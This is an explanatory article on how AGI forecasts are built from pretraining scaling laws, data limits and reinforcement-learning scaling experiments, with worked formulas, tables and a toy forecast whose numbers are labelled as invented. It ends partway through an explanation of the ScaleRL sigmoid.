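# Forecasting AGI from scaling laws, reinforcement learning and emergent abilities

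## What a forecast of AGI is built from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses roughly this definition, as does OpenAI's charter. Forecasters differ by decades over when AGI will arrive. The review reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and models based on computing power, and 2047 from the latest large survey of AI researchers, which asked about a related milestone.

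Most quantitative forecasts rest on research into how AI models improve as developers spend more on them. Some studies measure scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls with more computing, more data or a larger model. Others measure the gains from reinforcement learning, a later kind of training by trial and reward. Researchers have also long disputed whether certain abilities appear abruptly as models grow, which would make those abilities hard to forecast.

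### The two stages of training

A language model is a very large formula that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. For example, "forecasting works" might split into "forecast", "ing" and "works". The adjustable numbers in the formula are called parameters. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two, a and b, while a large language model has billions or trillions. These start out random, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a guide for lay readers. Programmers don't enter facts about the world or rules of grammar by hand.

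In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next tokens more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) required. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. By early 2026 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

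Loss measures a model's average error in predicting the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 1/2 gives 0.69 and a probability of 1/8 gives 2.08, so the loss over those two tokens is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. In this example it is 4, so the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the two measures as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and the "log-perplexity" in OpenAI's published data is simply loss. Pachocki also describes pretraining as building a compressor, since a good predictor can give likely tokens short codes and so store the same text in less space.

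In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. If it tries a maths problem ten times and gets the right answer in three, training makes the steps of those three attempts more likely. The reward comes from people's preferences for some tasks, and often from a program that checks the answer for maths and code.

Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL, so a forecaster who looked only at pretraining loss would have missed it.

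### Two curves

One of the two curves that recur throughout this research is the power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute cut loss by 10%. Loss would go from 3.0 to 2.7 to 2.43, and the formula would be loss = a × C^(−0.046), where C is compute and a is a constant. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces loss by slightly less. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, which makes it tempting to extend the line beyond the data. A scaling law is a formula, often a power law, that researchers have fitted to experiments relating performance to compute, data or model size.

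A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. The standard one, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), gives 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% at x = −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Sigmoids suit quantities that cannot exceed 100%, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly. They are hard to forecast from early points alone, because a small error in those points can put the steep part in quite the wrong place.

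### From resources to a date

Most quantitative forecasts combine these pieces in the same order, and each step needs its own assumption. They first estimate the loss that a given amount of resources will produce, then the abilities that will result from that loss and RL, and then the point at which those abilities reach a milestone. Finally, they use the expected growth of resources to estimate the milestone's date.

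Predicting loss from resources requires the fitted curve to hold at sizes that nobody has yet tried. So far, the ability to predict text has improved smoothly with scale. A trend over calendar time is less reliable. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is about seven times as fast. Faster growth in compute or better training methods could explain the change without any scaling law having broken, but anyone who had extended the old trend in 2025 would have been badly wrong. Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training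 perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki concedes, along with the trouble of comparing loss between companies.

Forecasting abilities from loss and RL means assuming that usable skills follow from them in some known way. This holds on average, since models that predict text better are also better at many other things. Progress on single tasks is less smooth. CSET gives the example of three-digit addition, which models did poorly until they reached a certain size. The gains from RL also need their own forecast.

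Forecasters have to use tests as a substitute for real work when they judge whether AI abilities have reached a milestone. METR's software tasks, for instance, mostly lack the incomplete information and shared responsibilities of an actual job, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers may also train for a popular test, so that scores rise faster than the skill the test is meant to measure.

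The date of AGI depends on money, chips and electricity. Compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which compounds to roughly 3,000-fold over five years. According to the same report, chip production and energy could support such growth until about 2030. It is unclear whether investors will fund it, since each training run in the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

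### A toy forecast

The following example uses invented numbers to show every step of a forecast. In 2027 a company trains its best model with 10²⁶ operations and reaches a loss of 2.00. Effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra compute, then grows tenfold a year. Each tenfold increase cuts loss by 5%. RL improves the model as much as lowering the loss by a further 0.2 would. The share of tasks that the model solves on a broad test of paid work is a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^((loss − 0.2 − 1.5)/0.1)), and AGI arrives when that share reaches 90%.

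| Effective compute (FLOP) | Loss | Tasks solved | Year, steady growth | Year, slower growth after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.00 | 5% | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.90 | 12% | 2028 | 2028 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.81 | 26% | 2029 | 2029 |
| 10²⁹ | 1.71 | 46% | 2030 | 2030 |
| 10³⁰ | 1.63 | 67% | 2031 | 2032 |
| 10³¹ | 1.55 | 82% | 2032 | 2034 |
| 10³² | 1.47 | 91% | 2033 | 2036 |
| 10³³ | 1.40 | 95% | 2034 | 2038 |
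| 10³⁴ | 1.33 | 98% | 2035 | 2040 |
| 10³⁵ | 1.26 | 98.8% | 2036 | 2042 |
| 10³⁶ | 1.20 | 99.3% | 2037 | 2044 |

With steady growth in compute, the forecast date is 2033. If each tenfold increase after 2030 takes two years instead of one, the date moves to 2036, even though the relations between compute, loss and ability are unchanged. For a forecaster who required 99% of the tasks, the same slowdown would delay the date by seven years, from 2037 to 2044, because more of the required growth would come after 2030.

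*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Replacing steady compute growth with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, moved the date for month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability and delayed it by seven years at 80%. The forecast assumes that better training methods come from running more experiments, so compute is the bottleneck. The delay could be shorter if the labour of AI researchers, human or artificial, matters more than the forecast assumes.

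A forecast can depend heavily on an assumption with little data behind it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a model with 33 parameters, one of which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), observes that this parameter alone could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and uses a sigmoid to turn effective compute into the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It also relies on guesswork. To raise that share from 50% to 73%, effective compute has to increase by a factor of between 4.5 and 67, a range that Kwa takes from other forecasting models and from asking colleagues.

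### What the date is a date of

The 90% in the toy forecast was a choice of target, and real forecasters choose different targets. Surveys usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, this meant machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. More recent surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues use a much stricter definition, machines that outperform people at every task. Grace's respondents also gave dates for the full automation of labour, and their median was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. Part of that gap is real, since employers would also have to adopt the machines. But Sarma and colleagues also treat it as a sign that the wording of a question strongly affects the answer.

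Other researchers score AI against a theory of human cognition. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten domains, and by their measure GPT-4 reached 27% of AGI and GPT-5 reached 57%. The term "transformative AI" is defined by consequences rather than skills, and refers to AI that causes a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

Many recent forecasts predict narrower milestones inside AI companies instead of AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can do all of an AGI project's coding. A company at that point would give up its human software engineers before it gave up AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also do the rest of the research, including choosing which experiments to run. These milestones are easier to tie to existing tests than AGI is, and they matter because AI that does AI research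 could speed up later progress. Neither is AGI as defined above, since an AI could write all of a company's software and still be unable to run a hospital ward or a building site. A forecast of 2030 for the Automated Coder is therefore compatible with a forecast of 2040 for AGI.

Even with a fixed definition, a capability can exist in one company's laboratory long before people use it widely, and longer still before it shows up in economic statistics. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after adoption. They doubt that AI will take as long, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

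### Trends, causes and judgement

Forecasters also differ in how they arrive at a date. The simplest method is to extend a trend. The AI Futures Project gives a deliberately crude example: leading AI companies had revenues of about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This calculation uses no theory of AI, so it can't predict when growth might stop, and every earlier technology boom leveled off.

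A causal model breaks the trend into its drivers, such as compute, researchers and training methods, and specifies how each affects the others. Forecasters can use it to estimate what would happen if, for instance, chip supply stalled, which they can't do with a bare trend. It requires more assumptions, however, and the AI Futures Project admits that only some of its parameter values are supported by data. When the group rebuilt its forecasting model in 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Most of that shift came from better modelling of the same processes rather than from new developments in AI.

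Asking experts for a date draws on knowledge that nobody has put into an equation, including their sense of which problems are close to being solved. But the date doesn't show their reasoning, so two researchers who both answer "2040" may agree about nothing else. Neither has a track record of forecasting AGI to check.

In practice, forecasters mix all three. The AI Futures Project's causal model starts from the measured trend in time horizons and fills its gaps with intuitive estimates. Eli Lifland, one of its builders, then adjusts the result by hand. With Lifland's settings, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland's personal forecast was mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which it leaves out.

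## Pretraining experiments on parameters, data and compute

The step from resources to loss is the easiest part of a forecast to test, because a laboratory can train hundreds of small models cheaply. These experiments vary the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Together they determine the compute, C = 6ND. For every token, each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more operations to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

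### Measuring a scaling law

With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a laboratory could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with a billion parameters on a billion tokens. A very small model can't capture many of the patterns in the text, while a very large one uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text. When researchers train models of several sizes on the same budget and plot final loss against size, they therefore get a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is the best size for that budget.

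They then repeat the exercise at larger compute budgets, plot the best model size against the budget on logarithmic axes, and fit a straight line. Extending the line gives the best model size for a compute budget that nobody has yet used. A similar curve for the loss predicts performance, and OpenAI later used one to forecast GPT-4's final loss.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI published the first influential results for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as the other resources were plentiful. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters cut loss by 5% and ten times the compute cut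 it by 11%. The network's proportions hardly mattered, since deep, narrow models and shallow, wide ones of the same size reached losses within a few percent of each other.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to train larger models, with the number of parameters N growing as C^0.73, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute would train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text. Developers broadly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

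Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) concluded instead that parameters and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of 3.2 for ten times the compute. The team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the scaling. The U-curve procedure, with nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, gave N growing as C^0.49, and the other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. By these estimates, Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget.

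To check, the team trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of compute as for Gopher, almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, which is good evidence that the line held well beyond the data it was fitted to. But this was a single check, because the team had only these two runs at large scale.

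Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their advice and that of Kaplan's team to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training. Developers usually lower it as a run goes on, but Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that it accounted for little of the difference. They first reproduced the older result, an exponent of about 0.84 on one dataset. Counting the compute of the network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up period at the start of training lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, which Hoffmann's team had thought essential, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning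 the batch size and other settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, and this last step worked without lowering the learning rate at all during training.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. Starting from Chinchilla's formula, it gets roughly Kaplan's exponent when it restricts the models to Kaplan's small sizes and leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. In both explanations, the distortions were worst in the smallest models. For instance, the last layer made up about 10% of the compute in Porian's larger models and about 90% in the smallest. An error of that kind changes the slope of the fitted line, so it grows as the line is extended.

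### The loss formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss itself:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the second term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.083, and the third is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

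With ten times the compute, split equally between parameters and data, the model would have 221 billion parameters and be trained on 4.4 trillion tokens. The size term would fall to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, for a loss of 1.86.

Ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.07 per token, which is less than 4% of the total. Most of the total is the floor, and the part above the floor fell by 29%. The gains also multiply across tokens, so a passage of 100 tokens typically becomes more than a thousand times as probable.

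Forecasters can't use the formula to work out how much such a gain matters in practice, but comparing Gopher with Chinchilla gives a rough idea. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.056 lower than Gopher's, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. A small fall in loss can therefore accompany a useful gain in ability, so forecasters need to predict loss very precisely. Near Chinchilla's size, an error of 0.01 in the loss corresponds to about a third more compute.

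### How well the constants are known

The published constants were wrong by more than that. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not get the original data, so they recovered 245 of the points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They dropped five outliers, refitted the same formula and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

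Part of the discrepancy came from rounding. The exponent b was 0.2849 in Hoffmann's working files and 0.28 in print. Restoring the missing digits of all the constants lowers Chinchilla's predicted loss by 0.016, about a fifth of the reduction expected from ten times the compute. The rest arose because the fitting program stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The early stop also explained the team's extremely narrow error margins, since margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

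| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, published constants | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

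The two fits' predicted losses for Chinchilla differ by only 0.037, but the gap widens as the fits are extrapolated to more compute. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published constants predict a loss of 1.814. According to the refit, no amount of compute could reduce the loss that far.

The refit also removes an inconsistency between Hoffmann's methods. At the best split of a fixed budget, the product of a and the size term equals the product of b and the data term. Otherwise, shifting compute from one to the other would lower the loss. For Chinchilla, the published constants give products of 0.028 and 0.046, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text, at about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20. With the refit, both products are 0.028 and the best ratio is about 20.

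Even a carefully fitted scaling formula can give very uncertain predictions for much larger training runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute predicted for a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread arose because the fitting programs had not found the best fit. But the factor was still 75 in artificial data, where the researchers could prove that two fits were both within 1% of the best possible.

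If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 14 equals 1.6 years of growth and a factor of 146 equals 3.1 years. A forecast that uses a single fitted curve leaves out this uncertainty, which exists before any assumptions about abilities or investment.

### When the text runs short

The formula assumes that every token is new, but new tokens are becoming harder to find. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year. The obvious response is to train for several epochs, or full passes over the same text.

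*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of how repeating training data affects performance, based on about 400 training runs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, had a final loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens. The gains from repetition shrank quickly after about 16 epochs. In the paper's formula, the value of repeated text decays exponentially, and no amount of repetition can beat a single pass over about 16 times as much fresh text.

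In that formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice, repeating text too often can cause overfitting, where the model starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. In the simplest version, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of epochs after the first, N is the size of the model, and U is the number of unique tokens. The penalty therefore grows with model size as well as repetition.

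The team tested the idea by training models with the parameter and epoch counts given by each formula. With 500 million unique tokens, they doubled the compute from 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the higher budget, the Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, and the extra compute made the model worse, raising perplexity from 18.95 to 20.44. The new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and perplexity fell from 18.48 to 17.73.

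In other experiments, more compute lowered loss only up to a point when the amount of text was fixed. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) directly compared runs on repeated data with runs on fresh data. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. With half a billion unique tokens, a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs had the lowest predicted loss. Beyond that point, more compute raised the loss however they divided it between model size and epochs.

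This ceiling depends on the training method, which Chai and Xiong kept the same throughout. Kim and colleagues trained models on just 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then made weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, up to 30 times stronger than usual, and loss fell steadily with size across all the models they trained. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered loss further. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combination. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay helped, cutting their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

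A shortage of text should slow the fall in loss, but how much depends on methods that are still improving. The experiments are also small. Lovelace's largest dataset had 6 billion unique tokens, while large models train on trillions, so a fivefold saving at 200 million tokens may not hold at that scale.

### One recipe, one dataset

The constants in a scaling law apply to a particular way of training on a particular kind of text. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) state that changing the network design, data or training settings changes the constants in their extended formula. Even the token vocabulary affects the loss. The 2022 formula therefore can't be relied on to predict a 2026 model's actual loss from its numbers of parameters and training tokens.

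The exponent for model size was similar across datasets. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the U-curve procedure on ordinary web text and on computer code, they got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53, close to the original 0.49. The ideal ratio of tokens to parameters is less stable, and other researchers have found that it is lower for higher-quality data.

Developers also have reasons to ignore the ideal ratio. It minimises loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues note that some developers train on 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of 20. With Chinchilla's compute, such a model would have 7 billion parameters and train on 14 trillion tokens. By the refit formula, its loss would be 2.03 instead of 1.97. The developer would give up about the same reduction in loss as a tenfold increase in compute provides, in return for a model that costs about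 a tenth as much to run. A forecaster who inferred this model's loss from its training compute alone would underestimate it.

A model with lower loss can still do worse on some tasks. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on average on MMLU but did worse on four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Lovelace and colleagues scored their small models on 19 language tasks and on perplexity. In two of their three comparisons, the older formula for repeated data produced a model with better perplexity than the Chinchilla formula, but a slightly worse score on the tasks. The differences were tiny, and lower loss generally went with better results. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth progress in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

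### Why a power law?

There is no settled explanation for the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it hard to say when to trust them. The existing explanations differ in what they imply about how the curve might end.

Hoffmann and colleagues derived their formula from statistics. It treats a model's loss as the sum of the unavoidable uncertainty of text (E), the error of the best possible model with N parameters, and the error from training on a limited amount of data, D. For simple two-layer networks, theory suggests that the size term should shrink as 1/N^0.5. For training methods that make one pass over the data, the data term can shrink no faster than 1/D^0.5. The measured exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, are both lower, so better methods might make loss fall faster. Under the formula, loss approaches E gradually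 as the other two terms shrink. The derivation assumes a single pass over the data, so it doesn't cover repeated text.

A geometric account explains the exponent by the number of features that matter for a prediction. It treats each example as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and assumes the model predicts by comparing a new case with its nearest neighbours. Ten times as many points make the gaps between them ten times smaller in one dimension, but only a fifth smaller in ten dimensions. Error then follows a power law whose exponent is roughly one divided by the number of features, though Kaplan and colleagues call this interpretation very rough. The law should hold until the gaps matter less than the randomness of the text, and its slope could change if a new kind of data had a different structure. The account is hard to test with the measured exponents, because Kaplan's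 0.095 for data would imply about ten features, while the refit's 0.366, which applies only to the loss above a floor, would imply about three.

Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most commonly needed. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.3, then after the model has learned the first n skills, the loss due to the rest is proportional to 1/n^0.3. Learning ten times as many skills therefore halves that loss. The model could learn each skill suddenly while its total loss falls smoothly, because no single skill contributes much to the total. On this view, the power law would fail if rare skills were less common than the pattern predicts, or if the training text contained no examples of them, since more compute would not help the model learn a skill that is missing from the data.

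Kaplan and colleagues made the one specific prediction that the scaling laws would break down, and they derived it from the laws themselves. If developers followed their advice, data would grow so slowly that the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two predictions crossed at roughly 10²⁴ operations and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and the team expected the laws to fail by then. The largest training runs have since used about a hundred times that much compute, and loss has continued to fall. The conflict depended on data growing slowly, and after Chinchilla developers began to train on far more text.

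## Reinforcement learning experiments on compute and performance

Researchers can measure pretraining by loss, which falls smoothly as compute grows. Reinforcement learning (RL) has no equally natural measure, because its score is the reward, which each task's designers define. Finding a scaling law in RL therefore first requires a score that changes smoothly with compute. The earliest RL scaling results came from games.

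### Playing strength in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The training method, AlphaZero, uses no human games. Each network starts by playing random moves against itself. A search through possible continuations improves on the network's choices, and training adjusts the network towards the improved moves.

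Jones measured playing strength in Elo, the rating system used in tournament chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each should win. A player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time, and one 400 points ahead about 91%. For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of compute. The curve was flat at the level of random play, then rose in a straight line, then flattened at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the compute added about 500 points, so a network with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of their games.

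Larger Hex boards are harder, and each step up in size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well. Jones had wondered whether a key insight would produce a sudden jump in playing strength, but saw none, though Hex has unusually simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

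### The trouble with raw reward

Most tasks have no opponent, and so no obvious rating. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a simple shooting game in which the player earns one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. Reaching an average of 5 or 10 points takes some skill in aiming and dodging, but getting from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill. The scoring rules therefore create steep and shallow stretches in a chart of points against compute, which makes extending the chart guesswork.

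Hilton and colleagues replaced the points with what they call intrinsic performance, the smallest amount of compute with which any network in the family reaches the same score. If a network in the family needs at least 10¹⁵ operations to average 12 points, then every network that averages 12 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵. On this scale, the results followed a power law in the size of the network and the amount of play, much like the power law Kaplan's team had found for language models. But the scale is of little use for predicting performance, because to convert 10¹⁸ operations back into points, someone must already have used that much compute and measured the score.

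Their experiments also showed that the amount of training RL needs varies greatly between tasks. For the most efficient use of compute, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the strategy game Dota 2 as on recognising handwritten digits. One reason may be the delay between actions and rewards. When the team artificially spread the credit for each reward in the digit task over a longer run of earlier actions, the amount of practice required rose roughly in proportion to the length of that run. If the same holds for useful work, training a model on month-long projects would take far more compute than training it on short puzzles. However, the digit task is a very simple stand-in for such work, because each digit is unrelated to the one before.

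### An Elo score for single-player games

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied Elo ratings to single-player games. They trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, an exploration game in which the player fights enemies and descends through a dungeon. They set aside 1,024 versions of each game and had every agent play all of them. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a version won it, and a tie counted as half a win for both. They used the win rates between all pairs to calculate each agent's rating, with random play set at zero. The ratings depend only on the order of the scores, so a ten-point bonus can't distort the scale.

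The team used a single training algorithm. They first searched for the best batch size and learning rate at budgets between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations and fitted power laws to the results. At 10¹⁷ operations, the settings these laws predicted scored within about 2% of the best settings they found. They then trained networks of several sizes at each budget from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, with ten repeats of each, and fitted a straight line to the best rating at each budget. A tenfold increase in compute added 241 rating points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax.

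| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Achieved Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 | +41 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 | −45 |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,392 | 1,312 | +80 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 | +81 |

These are good predictions by the standards of RL. An error of 80 points means the predicted agent would beat the real one about 61% of the time instead of 50%. Lines fitted to the raw score predicted much less accurately, and in Craftax the line did not fit the data used to draw it. The largest Craftax run set a record with 54.0% of the maximum score, up from 20.6%, though it used over 30 times as much play.

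Still, both predictions at 10¹⁹ operations were too high. With the network size given by the law at each budget, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 210 points in StarPilot and only 123 in Craftax, little more than half of what the line implied. Progress may have begun to level off, or another network size might have done better, since the team tried only one at 10¹⁹.

In Craftax at small compute budgets, the larger of two networks was ahead at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were swapping one skill for another. Agents learned to fight enemies first because that is easier than finding the way into the dungeon. But the door to the dungeon is always open on the opening level, so they don't need to fight there. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, agents learned to reach the door and stopped fighting. They could reuse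 the capacity that fighting had taken up, so a larger network had little advantage, and the smaller one got more practice for the same compute.

This is a conjecture, but the agents' success rates in fighting and in entering the dungeon are consistent with it. In pretraining, a model has to fit an ever larger body of text, so more capacity always helps, whereas an RL agent chooses its own experience and can stop practising something. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that one scaling law could cover every RL task. Their Elo ratings are also of limited use for forecasting, because they only rank agents against each other. A forecaster who knew that a future agent would reach a rating of 2,500 in Craftax still wouldn't know what it could do in the game.

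### ScaleRL: a sigmoid for language models

Language models are easier to score because much of their RL uses problems with checkable answers. The natural measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A sigmoid suits it better than a straight line does.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single chip, on testing this. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that it never trained on. The team fitted the resulting pass rates with this formula:

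R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A. B sets how steep the curve is around that point.

For the longest run, the fitted values were A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. The table below combines them with two invented values, a starting pass rate of 0.20 and a midpoint (C_mid) of 10,000 GPU-hours. At 50,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 0.2, and 0.2^1.70 is 0.065. The model has made 1/1.065, or 94%, of its total gain of 0.445, so its pass rate is 0.20 + 0.418 = 0.618.

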